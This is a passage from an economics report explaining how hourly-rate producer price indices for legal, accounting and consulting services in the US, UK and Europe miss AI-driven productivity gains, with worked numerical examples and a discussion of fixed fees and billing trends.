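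The legal index, as described, closely resembles the consulting index except in its treatment of hours. BLS adjusts the hours for a consulting project if the job comes to need fewer. The description of the legal index contains no such provision, so under the manual's definitions it counts as time-based pricing, except for wills and similar work. A law firm and a consultancy that saved the same amount of time with the same AI tool could therefore have different recorded output. Both descriptions are some years old, and BLS may have refined either method since, but they are specific enough that the difference is unlikely to be a wording error.

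The US consumer price index has a series for legal services that covers only fees that households pay. Households mostly hire lawyers for matters such as wills, divorces and house purchases, many of which have a recognisable price. American industry accounts once used the consumer index to deflate the whole legal industry, including law firms' work for companies. Eurostat and the OECD allow consumer prices as a substitute in producer price indices, but only after removing taxes, and they want statisticians to test whether business and household prices move together. There is little reason to expect that they do for legal services.

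BLS's method for pricing accounting falls between its methods for legal and consulting work. It relies mainly on model pricing, because a monthly survey can't follow an audit that happens once a year. The largest firms instead report an average billing rate for each staff grade, which is total fees divided by total hours billed, and BLS uses a representative contract only to weight the grades. These firms already track their prices this way, so the data are easy to collect. As a result, BLS measures prices by the hour at the accounting firms with the biggest AI budgets.

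### The European grades

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 December 2002* (2002) sorted these methods into three grades for EU members. An A method is the most appropriate, a B method is acceptable where a country cannot apply an A method, and countries may not use a C method.

For legal, accounting and consulting work, actual contract prices can be rated A if the statisticians control for changes in the service. Model pricing can also be rated A if the office updates the models regularly, the models are representative, and the prices reflect real margins and discounts. The model must also describe an output, not a list of inputs such as 20 partner hours and 100 analyst hours.

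Charge-out rates and realised hourly rates get a B. For accounting, the Commission said that they "miss out some of the productivity changes". It also gave a B to using a legal or accounting price index for consulting, on the grounds that the three kinds of work have similar costs. Engineering is graded similarly, with an A for sound model pricing and a B for hourly rates.

Input-cost methods for these services are graded C. An index of hourly charge-out rates ranks higher because the rates include the firm's profit and its other costs, but by the Commission's definitions it is not much better than a wage index at detecting productivity gains. With either method, a change in the amount of work done per hour appears as a change in price.

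Research and development has no A method, because a laboratory cannot sell the same discovery in two successive years. Using hourly fees is a B method for research sold on the market.

By these standards, most European price indices for legal services are second best. The grading permits this and gives a statistical office little incentive to take on the trouble and expense of an A method, since a country only has to show that one wasn't feasible.

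### What the national accounts use now

Price indices for services are fairly recent, so national accountants long relied on substitutes. For engineering, American accountants used to combine producer prices with wages per employee. In the UK, the ONS used alternative sources where it lacked a suitable services producer price index, and it planned to add the first set of improved indices to the national accounts in 2023.

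The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) used to apply a particularly crude deflator to nine services, based half on consumer prices excluding indirect taxes and half on average weekly earnings in the sector. Half of every pay rise therefore counted as a price rise, regardless of whether staff produced more. ONS has since replaced this formula with services producer price indices for those industries.

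The deflator for investment in research and development is still based on input costs. ONS (2025) builds it from the costs of labour, purchased materials and services, and capital, with labour making up more than 40 percent on average. The 2025 revision kept this method but brought in better wage data and updated the other price indices, which the office had not updated since 2020. If a laboratory used AI to get the same results with fewer researchers, its costs would fall and the accounts would record less research. ONS (2025) lists no changes to legal, accounting or consulting deflators.

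Even a well-designed price index can be miscalculated. In March 2025 the ONS paused publication of its producer price data because of a fault in how it linked one year's figures to the next. It used corrected producer and services price indices in that year's accounts.

The table lists the price measures used for the main professional services in the two countries. For all except research, the offices start from a producer price index, but they hold quite different things fixed when they compile it.

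| Work | Country | What the office updates | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work for businesses | US | Hourly rates and flat fees | Hours each person billed on a chosen project |
| Wills and other standard legal services | US | Price of the service | The service |
| Legal work | UK | Standard hourly rates and realisation ratio | Base-period hours by grade |
| Accounting, most firms | US | Price of a model job | The job |
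| Accounting, largest firms | US | Average billing rate for each grade | Weight of each grade in a chosen contract |
| Accounting, larger firms | UK | Standard hourly rates and realisation ratio | Mix of grades |
| Accounting, smaller firms | UK | Fee for a regular service | The service |
| Management consulting | US | Rates, realisation rate, expenses, and hours if the job needs a different number | The service |
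| Executive search | US | Executive's pay and the percentage fee | Type of post |
| Engineering, as in the manual's specimen | US | Hourly rates and hours needed | The job |
| Research and development investment | UK | Costs of labour, materials, services and capital | No finished service; input costs stand in for its price |

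## Why an hourly-rate price index removes a productivity gain

Most European price indices for legal services follow the price of an hour. If the deflator is the change in fees per hour, real output moves exactly in step with hours, so output per hour can't change, however much faster the lawyers work. The proof takes two lines:

price relative = receipts relative / hours relative

productivity relative = (receipts relative / price relative) / hours relative = hours relative / hours relative = 1

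The first line defines the realised hourly rate, and the second puts it into the standard productivity formula. Dividing receipts by that rate leaves only hours, and neither line depends on how much the lawyers got done.

The Eurostat-OECD manual on services prices illustrates this with an audit. An accounting firm spends 500 hours on the audit and charges €50,000. The following year it does the same audit in 450 hours for the same fee. The price and the service are the same, so output is unchanged and labour productivity has risen 11.11 percent (500 / 450 = 1.1111). But the firm now earns €111.11 an hour instead of €100, so an hourly-rate index records an 11.11 percent price rise. Dividing the fee by that index gives real output of €45,000 (50,000 / 1.1111), which is 10 percent lower than the year before. Hours are also 10 percent lower, so measured productivity growth is 0 percent.

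The size of the second fee does not affect measured productivity. If the firm had passed on the whole saving and charged €45,000, its hourly rate would have stayed at €100 and real output would still have fallen 10 percent. Productivity losses disappear in the same way. If an inexperienced team took 550 hours, the rate would fall to €90.91, real output would rise 10 percent, and measured productivity would again be flat.

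This error is called productivity bias, and it equals the growth in output per hour. The price of a job is the hourly rate multiplied by the hours it takes, so when a job takes fewer hours, the rate rises faster than the job's price by exactly that growth. If an index overstated inflation by one point every year, economists could still detect an acceleration in productivity, but the error in an hourly-rate index increases when productivity growth does. If AI raised a law firm's true productivity growth from 1 percent a year to 5 percent, the bias would also rise from 1 point to 5, and officially measured growth would stay at zero.

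An index that combines time-based prices with other pricing methods captures part of the gain. In the French index for lawyers, the components based on the price of time carried 81 percent of the weight. If all legal work became 3 percent more productive and the other components measured the gain perfectly, official statistics would record a gain of about 0.6 percent.

### When the result is not exact

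The proof assumes that the price index and the productivity figure use the same hours. In practice, a realised rate uses the hours a firm charges to clients, while official productivity uses the hours people work. The formula then becomes:

measured productivity relative = charged hours relative / worked hours relative

Measured productivity therefore rises if staff bill clients for a larger share of their time, and falls if they bill for a smaller share. The table shows the effect on an audit team that works 600 hours, bills 500 of them, and then saves 50 hours with AI.

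| Where AI saves the 50 hours, and what happens to them | Hours charged | Hours worked | Measured productivity | Actual productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the audit; the team works shorter weeks | 450 | 550 | down 1.8% | up 9.1% |
| On the audit; the time becomes slack | 450 | 600 | down 10% | unchanged |
| On the audit; the team does more audits | 500 | 600 | unchanged | up 11.1% |
| On uncharged administration; the team works shorter weeks | 500 | 550 | up 9.1% | up 9.1% |
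| On uncharged administration; the team does more audits | 550 | 600 | up 10% | up 10% |

An hourly-rate index captures time saved on overhead in full but misses time saved on billed work. If the time saved on billed work becomes slack, the index shows a fall in productivity that didn't happen. If AI removes hours that a partner would have struck off the bill, the gain is recorded, as it is for overhead, because the official count of hours falls while charged hours stay the same.

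The AI users among Choi and Xie's accountants logged 21 percent more billable hours than the others. If both groups worked the same total hours, official figures based on an hourly-rate index would show 21 percent more output per hour for the AI users, but would leave out any further gain from handling each client faster.

The mix of senior and junior staff also affects measured productivity. Suppose a job takes 100 hours of a junior's time at €100 and 20 hours of a partner's time at €400, for a total of €18,000. AI halves the junior's hours, the rates stay the same, and the bill falls to €13,000. An index that tracks each grade's rate separately shows no price change, so measured real output falls 28 percent. Total hours fall 42 percent, from 120 to 70, so measured productivity rises 24 percent, while the true rise is 71 percent. If the statistical office used a single average rate for the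 whole firm, that rate would rise from €150 to about €186, and measured productivity wouldn't change.

If AI instead lets the junior take over ten of the partner's hours, total hours stay at 120 and the bill falls to €15,000. The grade-by-grade index then shows productivity falling by 17 percent, although the client gets the same job from the same number of hours. The first pattern is probably more common so far, because juniors do much of the research and drafting that AI speeds up.

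The British method for law firms has the same effect as the grade-by-grade index. The ONS scales its price by what the firm actually billed, so dividing receipts by that price cancels the billings and leaves the current quarter's hours, weighted by standard rates. Measured legal output then rises only if lawyers charge more hours or if a larger share of the hours comes from lawyers with higher standard rates.

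### The American correction

Statistical offices have two main ways of correcting productivity bias. One is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' rule that consulting firms update the hours in a model job when the number needed changes.

If the auditors had billed by the hour, this rule would give the right answer. The model job would take 450 hours instead of 500 at the same €100 rate, so its price and receipts would both fall 10 percent. Real output would therefore stay the same, and productivity would rise 11.11 percent.

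But the respondent also has to estimate the realisation rate, and it must be consistent with the estimated hours. Suppose a consulting project takes 100 hours at $300 an hour and the client pays $27,000, so the realisation rate is 90 percent. AI cuts the work to 80 hours and the client still pays $27,000. The realisation rate is now 27,000 / 24,000, or 112.5 percent. If the firm reports both changes, the model price stays at $27,000 (80 × $300 × 1.125), which is correct. If it updates the realisation rate but leaves the hours at 100, the model price rises 25 percent to $33,750, although the client pays the same. If it updates the hours but keeps the old realisation rate, the model price falls 20 percent, and the index overstates the productivity gain.

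A firm that changes neither number reports the correct price in this example by accident. If it billed by the hour, the reported price would be wrong, because it would stay the same while the client's bill fell by a fifth.

### The British correction

British statisticians check for productivity changes by asking firms in a questionnaire whether they have introduced new technology, instead of re-estimating what a job requires. If a firm has, staff at the statistical office may adjust the index.

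A published example involves draughtsmen who get new drawing software. They now produce twice as many drawings an hour, and the firm doubles their hourly rate. A client pays the same for each drawing as before, but an unadjusted index would show that prices had doubled. The statisticians can divide the change in the rate by the change in output per hour:

adjusted price relative = rate relative / output-per-hour relative = 2 / 2 = 1

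If the draughtsmen work the same hours, the firm's receipts double, the price index stays flat, and real output doubles, as it should.

The adjustment works here because drawings are easy to count and the software doubled output all at once. But statisticians need to know how much productivity has grown before they can correct the index, and they use the index to measure that growth. Legal advice has no natural unit, so a law firm would have to guess its productivity gain. If the firm's rates rise 9 percent and it reports that AI has made its lawyers 3 percent more productive, the adjusted price rise is 1.09 / 1.03 − 1, or 5.8 percent. If the true gain is 6 percent, the correct price rise is 2.8 percent. An error of three points in the firm's guess therefore changes measured productivity growth by about three points.

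### Why AI is a hard case for both corrections

Both corrections work best when a firm buys a machine, sees a large change and can say when it happened. AI savings mostly arrive in small steps. In Merali's trial, a year of model progress cut task time by about 8 percent, or about 2 percent a quarter, and the savings across whole workplaces are much smaller. If AI shortened a 500-hour audit by 3 percent over a year, the firm would need to notice a saving of under four hours a quarter. Ordinary year-to-year differences between audits, such as untidy client records, would easily hide that.

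Firms may also take the British question to be about purchases. A law firm might truthfully report new technology in the quarter when it first subscribes to an AI tool, when its lawyers are still learning to use it and have saved little time. The supplier may then replace the underlying model several times under the same subscription. Because the firm has bought nothing new, it could reasonably answer no in the quarters when most of the savings arrive.

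Respondents also tend to repeat what they wrote last time. The ONS's check on prices that stay the same for several periods catches some of this, but a firm that raises its hourly rates every January would pass it even if the hours behind its prices were years out of date. The American rule has a similar weakness, since the hours stay the same unless the respondent changes them.

Many firms don't know the new hours anyway. A timesheet shows how long this year's merger took, but not how long the merger in the model would take now. To answer properly, someone would need to estimate how much time AI would save at each stage of the old job, then add the time for checking its output. The person who fills in the form may work in billing and know little about how the lawyers use AI, and the lawyers may not want to reveal how much time they save. If nine out of ten senior managers see no measurable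 improvement in productivity, as in the study The Economist reported, most would answer no in good faith.

Even a good answer may not affect the index, because the staff who collect the forms are not always the staff who calculate it. A collector has to recognise that a remark about a new AI tool matters and pass it on to a colleague, who has to decide how large an adjustment to make. The manual expresses doubt that these adjustments work in practice, and it was written in 2014, before firms had to estimate anything like the effect of a language model.

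These difficulties mostly make the index overstate inflation. If a firm doesn't notice its savings, can't measure them or doesn't bother to report them, the index counts the whole gain as a price rise. A firm could also overestimate its savings, particularly if it has just spent a lot on AI, and the index would then understate inflation. Some corrections probably do reach the American index, because BLS asks about a specific job. The number is unknown, because BLS's public description of the method gives no figures on how often consulting firms change the hours they report.

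### How large the bias has been

Researchers have tried to estimate the bias by comparing price indices that use different methods. *An audit of Services Producer Price Indices in OECD countries*, from the British economic statistics research centre ESCoE, describes one such study, which used regressions on the growth of services price indices in Britain and other countries.

In preliminary results from the project (slides on the website of Italy's statistical office, Istat, 2018), prices rose about 1 percent a year more slowly where the statistical office used model pricing than where it used time-based methods. The data covered 31 service activities in 16 countries from 2001 to 2016, with nearly 3,000 observations of price growth relative to each country's GDP deflator.

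The researchers then made a rough calculation for British professional, scientific and technical services, an industry group that also includes activities such as advertising. Using model pricing instead of time-based pricing might raise the group's measured labour productivity growth between 2006 and 2016 from 0.8 percent a year to 1.7 percent, or from about 8 percent to about 18 percent over the decade.

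These figures are only a rough guide, because statistical offices use hourly rates mostly for work that is hard to standardise. If the price of that work rises faster for other reasons, such as a shortage of specialists, the comparison would overstate the bias. The final analysis still found a small but statistically significant bias from time-based methods. A gap of about one percentage point a year is plausible, because it is close to the 1.1 percent long-run productivity growth that BLS estimates for American engineering firms.

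The study also found no evidence that British indices systematically overstate price growth. ESCoE reports that services prices rose more slowly on average in Britain than in most of the other countries, both in the raw data and relative to general inflation. This is good evidence against a problem specific to Britain, but not against productivity bias in general. If most countries price lawyers by the hour, all their indices could overstate price growth by a similar amount, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

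All these data predate generative AI, so the estimate reflects the ordinary productivity growth of 2001 to 2016. If AI raises productivity growth in work that statisticians price by the hour, the bias will grow by the same amount unless the corrections account for the increase.

Statistical offices have published little recent work on whether they do. In October 2025, the ONS set out its priorities for producer prices over the following 12 months. It planned to review its sample size and design, its data checks, its methods for filling in missing answers, the sales data behind its weights, and its index of input prices. The list includes nothing on time-based pricing or on adjusting for productivity, and the sample updates are for manufactured goods, such as food and chemicals, and for repairs. Better data checks might catch more repeated answers, though the ONS doesn't mention this as an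 aim. It intended to update the plan in spring 2026.

Much of the work responded to a 2023 review by Britain's statistics regulator, so the priorities partly reflect what the regulator had asked for. It was also reasonable to fix the basic systems first, after months without any published index.

Price statisticians were still discussing hourly rates in September 2026. The Voorburg Group, an international body of statisticians who work on services, scheduled a half-hour talk for its meeting that month by Eylul Polat of Turkey on using hourly rates in labour-intensive industries and adjusting them for quality. The programme also had a session on using generative AI to calculate price indices, but none specifically on how AI changes the prices that the indices are meant to measure. The International Monetary Fund was due to give an update on the revision of its producer price manual, which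 could give statistical offices new guidance on hourly rates.

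## What fixed fees and AI discounts change

An hourly-rate index misses productivity gains because it measures the price of an hour of work rather than the price of the finished job. A fixed fee is a price for the finished job, however many hours it takes. If AI pushes firms away from hourly billing, the missing gains might therefore start to appear in official figures without any change of method. That depends mostly on how the statistical office treats the fee.

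Suppose the firm in the contract review example charges $400 an hour, so ten hours of work used to cost the client $4,000. AI cuts the work to five hours at the same quality. Output per hour doubles, so the correct productivity gain is 100 percent. The table shows the gain that would be measured using each of three price indices. The first tracks the realised hourly rate, the second tracks the firm's standard hourly rate (which stays at $400 unless the table shows otherwise), and the third tracks the price of the finished review.

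| What the firm charges after AI | Client pays | Fee per hour | Gain with realised rates | Gain with standard rates | Gain with the finished review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, old rate | $2,000 | $400 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Hourly, standard rate doubled | $4,000 | $800 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed fee, kept at the old total | $4,000 | $800 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed fee, cut | $2,500 | $500 | 0% | 25% | 100% |
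| The same cut fee, entered as a new item with no price change | $2,500 | $500 | – | – | 25% |

With a $2,500 fee, the firm earns $500 an hour instead of $400, so an index of realised rates rises 25 percent. Dividing the fee by that index gives real output of $2,000 (2,500 / 1.25). That is half the old figure for half the hours, so measured productivity doesn't change. An index of the finished review's price falls 37.5 percent instead. Real output is then $4,000 (2,500 / 0.625), the same as before in half the hours, so measured productivity doubles.

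The measured gain is always zero with realised rates and 100 percent with the finished review, whether the client or the firm keeps the saving. With an index of standard rates, the gain depends on who keeps it. The five saved hours were worth $2,000 at the old rate, and a firm that charges a fixed $2,500 keeps $500 of that, or 25 percent. The index counts that 25 percent as a productivity gain and leaves out the part that went to the client.

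A discount on an hourly bill doesn't make the productivity gain show up in the statistics. Suppose the firm bills five hours at $400 and takes 10 percent off because AI did some of the work, so the client pays $1,800. A realised-rate index correctly shows a lower hourly price, but the measured productivity gain is still zero. If the statistical office follows standard rates and misses the discount, measured output falls 55 percent while hours fall 50 percent, so productivity appears to have dropped by 10 percent even though the lawyers became faster.

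*Law firms built a fortune on billable hours* (Balakrishnan, 2026) gives a similar example from Andrew Roy, an Alberta lawyer who ran a firm with a menu of flat prices. A lawyer who used to charge $600 for an hour spent on one contract can now review four contracts an hour at $200 each. The client pays two-thirds less per contract, and the lawyer earns $800 an hour. Output per hour has quadrupled, but a realised-rate index would record a 33 percent price rise and no productivity gain.

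### Joining a fixed fee to an hourly index

The last row of the table covers the switch from one kind of billing to the other. When a firm in the sample stops selling an item, the statistical office has to replace it with another. The office can compare the two prices directly, or it can splice the new item in, which means adding it to the index and assuming that the price did not change at the moment of the switch.

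If the office splices in the $2,500 fee, the price index stays flat while receipts for the review fall from $4,000 to $2,500. Measured output drops 37.5 percent and hours drop 50 percent, so measured productivity rises by a factor of 0.625 / 0.5, or 1.25, and three-quarters of the gain is missing from the measure. The index follows the fixed fee correctly from then on, but it never includes the initial price cut, so measured output stays permanently too low.

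A splice causes no error if the firm keeps the fee at $4,000, because the price didn't change. The error grows as the fee falls. At $1,500 the measured productivity relative is 0.375 / 0.5, or 0.75, a 25 percent fall, even though the lawyers now do the job twice as fast.

Statisticians could reasonably splice here if the old item in the sample was an hour of a partner's time, because there would be no earlier price for a whole review to compare with the new fee. The office could instead ask the firm what the client paid for such a review before the work got quicker. But if it asks what the review would cost by the hour today, the firm will answer $2,000, and the $2,500 fee will look like a 25 percent price rise, which brings the measured gain back to zero.

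### The same price with fewer lawyers

*AI Dark Output*, an essay from the AI and chip newsletter SemiAnalysis, argues that the national accounts will miss much of what AI produces, but makes an exception for firms with market power. If such a firm charges the same price for AI's work as it did for a person's, the essay argues, the value appears as higher margins and the accounts record it correctly.

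The firm that keeps its $4,000 fee has the same receipts and a smaller wage bill, so its profits rise, and the accounts measure its nominal output and value added correctly. Real output also depends on the deflator. An index that prices the finished review shows no price change, so measured productivity correctly doubles. A realised-rate index shows the price doubling, so the accounts record half as much legal work, no gain in productivity, and a rise in profits that looks like pure inflation.

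An index of standard hourly rates does better here, although price statisticians rightly consider it inferior because it ignores what clients actually pay. It correctly shows no price change when the fixed fee is unchanged, but only because the firm did not change its standard rates.

An index based on pay would also go wrong because, as SemiAnalysis itself describes, average pay rises if firms shed their junior staff first, even though nobody has had a raise. Suppose average pay at the firm rises 20 percent this way and the statistics office uses it as the price. Measured real output then falls to 1 / 1.2, or 83 percent, of its old level, and the measured gain on the review is 67 percent instead of 100.

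### What statistical offices do with a fixed fee

The ONS's method for law firms converts a fixed fee back into an hourly rate. If the fee stays at $4,000, the realisation ratio is 4,000 / 2,000, or 2, because five hours would bring in only $2,000 at the standard rate. The calculated price is then $8,000, twice the base price, so the productivity gain doesn't appear in measured output. The method would still measure output in hours even if every British law firm moved to fixed fees.

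The American legal price index is more likely to capture AI productivity gains, because BLS has firms update any flat fees in the projects they report. If a sampled project has a flat fee for a defined service, the price stays the same when lawyers work faster, so the gain shows up in the statistics. For the largest American accounting firms, however, BLS divides total fees by total hours billed, so an audit sold for an agreed fee enters the index as an hourly rate.

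Subscriptions cause more trouble because the fee isn't tied to particular hours. Statistics Netherlands had this problem with a Dutch tax office, whose subscriptions broke the hourly-rate index. Suppose a client pays €600 a quarter, and the office spends ten hours on the client's affairs in the quarter when the tax return is due and four in the next. The realised hourly rate rises from €60 to €150, which looks like a 150 percent price increase even though the subscription fee hasn't changed. Tracking the price of the subscription itself, with a fixed list of what it includes, avoids the problem.

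The Dutch statistical office, Centraal Bureau voor de Statistiek, has since changed its methods. Its *Services producer price index* (2025) describes model pricing for about half of the service branches and unit values for the others. A unit value would solve the subscription problem only if the unit were a tax return or a year's subscription, and no longer an hour.

A fixed fee is also most useful for measuring prices when the job stays the same from year to year. The flat price of a standard shareholder agreement can go straight into an index without anyone estimating hours. Lawsuits differ, so the statistical office has to ask what the firm would now charge for last year's case, and the firm will probably work that out from hours and rates. *These Am Law Firms Lead the Way on AFAs* (Maloney, 2026) describes a litigation practice that now charges a fixed price per month, with three or four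 price levels depending on the matter. If AI shortens its cases, clients pay for fewer months, and an index of the monthly price would miss the whole gain.

### How much work has a fixed price

Clients have pushed law firms for alternatives to hourly billing since the 2008 financial crisis. In a 2019 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Joseph Valentine described how companies short of credit cut their spending on outside lawyers and demanded discounts or alternative fees. In a survey of law firms with more than 50 lawyers, 93 percent used some form of non-hourly billing in 2016. Of all the firms surveyed, 74 percent did so at clients' request, up from 59 percent in 2010.

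Discounts deepened at the same time. Law firms collected 92.7 percent of their standard rates in 2005 and less than 83 percent in 2016. A price index based on standard rates would have overstated price growth by about one percentage point a year over that period, which is as large as the estimates of productivity bias from the years before generative AI.

Producer prices for legal services rose 4.6 percent a year from 2002 to 2008 and 3.0 percent a year from 2009 to 2018. Valentine attributes part of the slowdown to alternative fees. His regressions confirm that the trend changed after 2008. But they include only a time trend and a marker for the financial crisis, so they can't separate the effect of alternative fees from the effects of weak demand, outsourcing or lower overall inflation.

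The 93 percent figure counts firms that used any non-hourly billing, but the share of money billed that way has changed little. According to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), 90 percent of legal spending still goes through standard hourly arrangements, based on its billing data from corporate legal departments. Maloney, using law firms' own answers to an annual survey, reports that alternative fees brought in an average of 16.4 percent of revenue at the Am Law 200, the 200 American firms with the highest revenue, in the 2025 financial year. The share was 14.6 percent in 2018 and 16.6 percent in 2020, so it has not risen since 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Balakrishnan reports figures from Clio, a legal software company, in which the hourly share of firms' revenue fell from 85 percent in 2016 to 81 percent in 2023.

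Even these numbers overstate the amount of fixed-price work. Valentine's list of alternative fees includes a blended hourly rate for partners and associates, hourly billing up to a cap, and a fixed fee for one part of a job with hourly rates for the rest. A blended rate is still a price per hour, and a capped fee becomes an ordinary hourly bill once AI brings the hours below the cap.

If at most a tenth of legal spending has a fixed price, and the index tracks all those prices perfectly, a 5 percent productivity gain across all legal work would show up as about half a percent at most. The splice problem must also be small because so little work has a fixed price, but it would grow if firms began to switch on a larger scale. If one percent of legal work moved to fixed fees each year, with fees cut by 37.5 percent and the office splicing in every new fee, measured output growth would be nearly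 0.4 percentage points a year too low.

Some large firms already earn much of their revenue from alternative fees. According to Maloney, the share is about 41 percent at DLA Piper and 55 percent at Chapman and Cutler, which handles many similar transactions. Kirkland & Ellis, the largest law firm in the world by revenue, says it earns about 30 percent of its litigation revenue this way, up from a modest amount five years ago. Blane Prescott, a consultant whom Maloney interviewed, thinks firms used to set fixed fees on gut feeling and can now estimate them properly from data on past cases.

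But in a survey of 75 law firms by the consultancy LawVision, also reported in Maloney's article, only 11 had meaningfully changed their pricing because of AI. Forecasts that technology will end hourly billing have a poor record. TaxProf Blog's *Will AI End the Billable Hour, Finally?* traces them back through the data-analysis boom of the 2010s and the internet to 1993, when the technology was word processing. According to the post, hourly billing survives because it divides the risk of a job running long in a way that lawyers and clients can both accept.

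Thomson Reuters adds that law firms and their clients are waiting for each other. Clients want firms to propose new kinds of fee that reflect AI's savings, while firms complain that clients convert every proposal back into hours and compare the result with last year's rates. A realised-rate index is calculated the same way.

### Discounts, rate rises and who keeps the saving

Clients have started asking law firms to pass on their savings from AI. *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings*, from the trade publication LawFuel (September 2026), reported that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi wanted to know why their outside lawyers' bills weren't falling if AI was making the work faster. Harris's *From 40 Hours To 4*, also in LawFuel, describes explicit AI discounts in this year's tenders for legal work, and software that checks invoices for hours that don't fit the automation a firm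 has advertised. Colliander (2026), in *Kunderna vill ha AI-rabatt* ("Clients want an AI discount"), describes the same dispute and notes that law firms have so far raised their hourly prices instead.

There is little sign that AI has saved clients much money. The best survey is by the Association of Corporate Counsel, the professional body for in-house lawyers, and the software company Everlaw. Harris reports that nearly 60 percent of the in-house lawyers surveyed had seen no noticeable savings from their outside firms' use of AI by October 2025, and only 13 percent pointed to fewer billable hours. Thomson Reuters found that more than 80 percent of senior in-house lawyers don't require their outside firms to use AI.

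These answers could mean that law firms are saving time and keeping the proceeds, as LawFuel claims in its headline, or that they aren't saving much time. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, but workplace evidence of savings of only a few percent makes the second quite plausible.

A lawyer who bills for hours that AI saved risks professional discipline, according to an Above the Law article on a survey of lawyers. Under hourly billing, the legitimate way for a firm to keep its revenue is to raise its rate, and a large time saving would require a large increase. Above the Law's *Less Hours Worked & Fewer Lawyers Needed* gives the example of a lawyer who cuts a 25-hour brief to ten hours and would have to raise the rate from $300 an hour to $750 to earn the same fee.

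A firm can easily make up for a small saving in hours by raising its rates. If it saves 4 percent of its hours, it needs to raise rates by 4.2 percent to earn the same. The rates that clients agreed to pay law firms rose 7.3 percent in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters, while inflation was about 3 percent, so firms could have kept a saving of that size without anybody noticing. They probably raised rates for other reasons. Demand for legal work surged that year, and Thomson Reuters found that firms were not citing AI to justify their rates and were more worried about proving they were still worth what they charged.

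A small saving could also come out of time that firms aren't paid for. Firms collect only 85.6 percent of the value of associates' time, the lowest share of any group of lawyers, because partners write off some of it and clients refuse to pay for some. Thomson Reuters suggests that AI can remove this unpaid time without reducing revenue, and a saving of a few percent would fit within it. Even an hourly-rate index would record the gain, as it does any saving on hours that the firm doesn't charge for.

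Companies have found it easier to change law firms than to win discounts. Thomson Reuters reports that clients paid less per hour for the average legal service in 2025 than in 2024, although the average firm's rates rose 7.3 percent. Clients had moved work from the 100 largest firms, where the average lawyer's standard rate passed $1,000 an hour, to firms that charge around $600. If 100 hours of work move from a $1,000 lawyer to a $600 lawyer, fees fall 40 percent, but neither firm has changed its price. A price index that follows each firm's own rates shows no change, so measured output falls 40 percent for the same number of hours, even if the cheaper lawyers do the job equally well and productivity has not fallen.

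Two October 2026 reports by legal software vendors, which have an interest in the findings, suggest that clients may get their savings by other routes. *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) summarises both reports. Clio finds that AI is raising billable hours, and Everlaw finds that in-house lawyers are using AI to spend less on outside firms. If Clio is right, firms are filling the saved time with other paid work.

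### Consulting and accounting fees

There is much less evidence on fees outside law. Birjandi and Zadeh, in *ProMarket*, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, look at economic consultants who analyse data and testify in lawsuits. The average hourly fee for expert witnesses rose about 4.6 percent a year, from $200 in 2006 to $451 in 2024. At Charles River Associates, one of the few such firms to publish accounts, revenue per consultant rose from about $621,000 to $727,000 in the 2024 financial year, while the number of consultants fell 5.8 percent.

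Birjandi and Zadeh interpret this as fewer analysts producing more. It could equally reflect higher rates, busier consultants or a larger share of senior staff, and 2024 was early for AI to have had such an effect. Revenue per consultant rose 17 percent, and an index based on realised hourly rates would record the whole rise as inflation unless consultants also billed more hours.

There are good reasons why consultants might keep their savings from AI for some time. Clients can't tell from an invoice which hours involved AI. Companies in a big lawsuit care less about an expert's price than about whether the expert's methods will survive cross-examination. Fields such as drug patents have few credible experts, and a client may not want to argue about fees with someone about to testify for it. These reasons apply much less to routine bookkeeping, where clients can compare prices.

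The available figures for accountants come from vendors. In its *Benchmark report Accountancy Q4*, Simplicate, a Dutch company that sells software to such firms, puts average annual revenue at Dutch accountancy practices at €137,000 per full-time worker. It advises practices that become more efficient with AI to adjust their prices so that revenue per worker also rises. An hourly-rate index would count that rise as inflation unless it came from extra hours.

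## Better advice, extra work and work that clients now do themselves

The examples so far assume that a client buys the same job from the same kind of firm before and after AI. An index that tracked the price of every such job would record those gains correctly. But AI can also improve the advice, make it worth doing work that nobody used to pay for, and let clients do a professional's work themselves. A price index for existing services does not capture these changes. Leaving out some of the resulting gains is an error in the accounts, while others fall outside the definition of GDP.

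### Putting a price on better advice

When a service improves, the national accounts should in principle show more output, even if the fee stays the same. Suppose a law firm still charges $4,000 for a contract review but now uses AI to check its work. Last year its reviews missed a costly clause in four contracts out of 100, and this year they miss one in two out of 100. If a missed clause costs the client $20,000 on average, the better review saves each client an expected $400 (0.02 × $20,000). Statisticians could treat the $400 as payment for the improvement and subtract it, as Statistics Canada does when an audit grows:

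quality-adjusted price relative = (4,000 − 400) / 4,000 = 0.9

Dividing the unchanged fee by 0.9 gives real output of $4,444, or 11 percent more than last year. Without the adjustment, the improvement adds nothing to measured output.

The calculation needs a measure of outcomes, here how often reviews miss a clause and what a miss costs. A bad clause may cause trouble years later or never, and the client can't tell at the time how good the review was. Tax advice and engineering have outcomes that are easier to observe, such as penalties and repair costs, but these also depend on how strict the tax authority is and how good the builder was. Quality is even harder to measure in litigation. One side's win is the other's loss, so if AI makes the lawyers on both sides better, the share of cases that clients win doesn't change.

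Speed is easier to price, because clients sometimes pay extra for it. If a firm used to charge $4,600 for a one-day contract review and $4,000 for a one-week review, and now delivers every review in a day for $4,000, the price of a one-day review has fallen 13 percent. A price index that specified only "a contract review" would show no change.

Coyle and Poquiz suggest using customer ratings and performance benchmarks to adjust for quality, and they report that official statisticians have done virtually no work on how AI improves services. Ratings would show whether advice was quick and clear, but a client who doesn't know about a missed clause can't give the lawyer a lower rating for it. Benchmark scores don't measure how much clients value an improvement. If graders score AI-assisted memos 10 percent higher, clients might value them 1 percent more or 50 percent more.

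In practice, statisticians and firms often fall back on hours to adjust for changes in a service, as Canadian accounting firms do when they estimate how much an audit has changed. AI could push this adjustment in the wrong direction. If a tool lets auditors test every transaction instead of a sample, and in less time, a comparison of hours would wrongly suggest that the client received less service.

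### When more documents add no value

Counts of pages, citations or cases are a poor substitute for data on outcomes, as recent lawsuits in American federal courts show. AI has made it much easier to write a complaint, the document that starts a civil case, and more people now file one without a lawyer.

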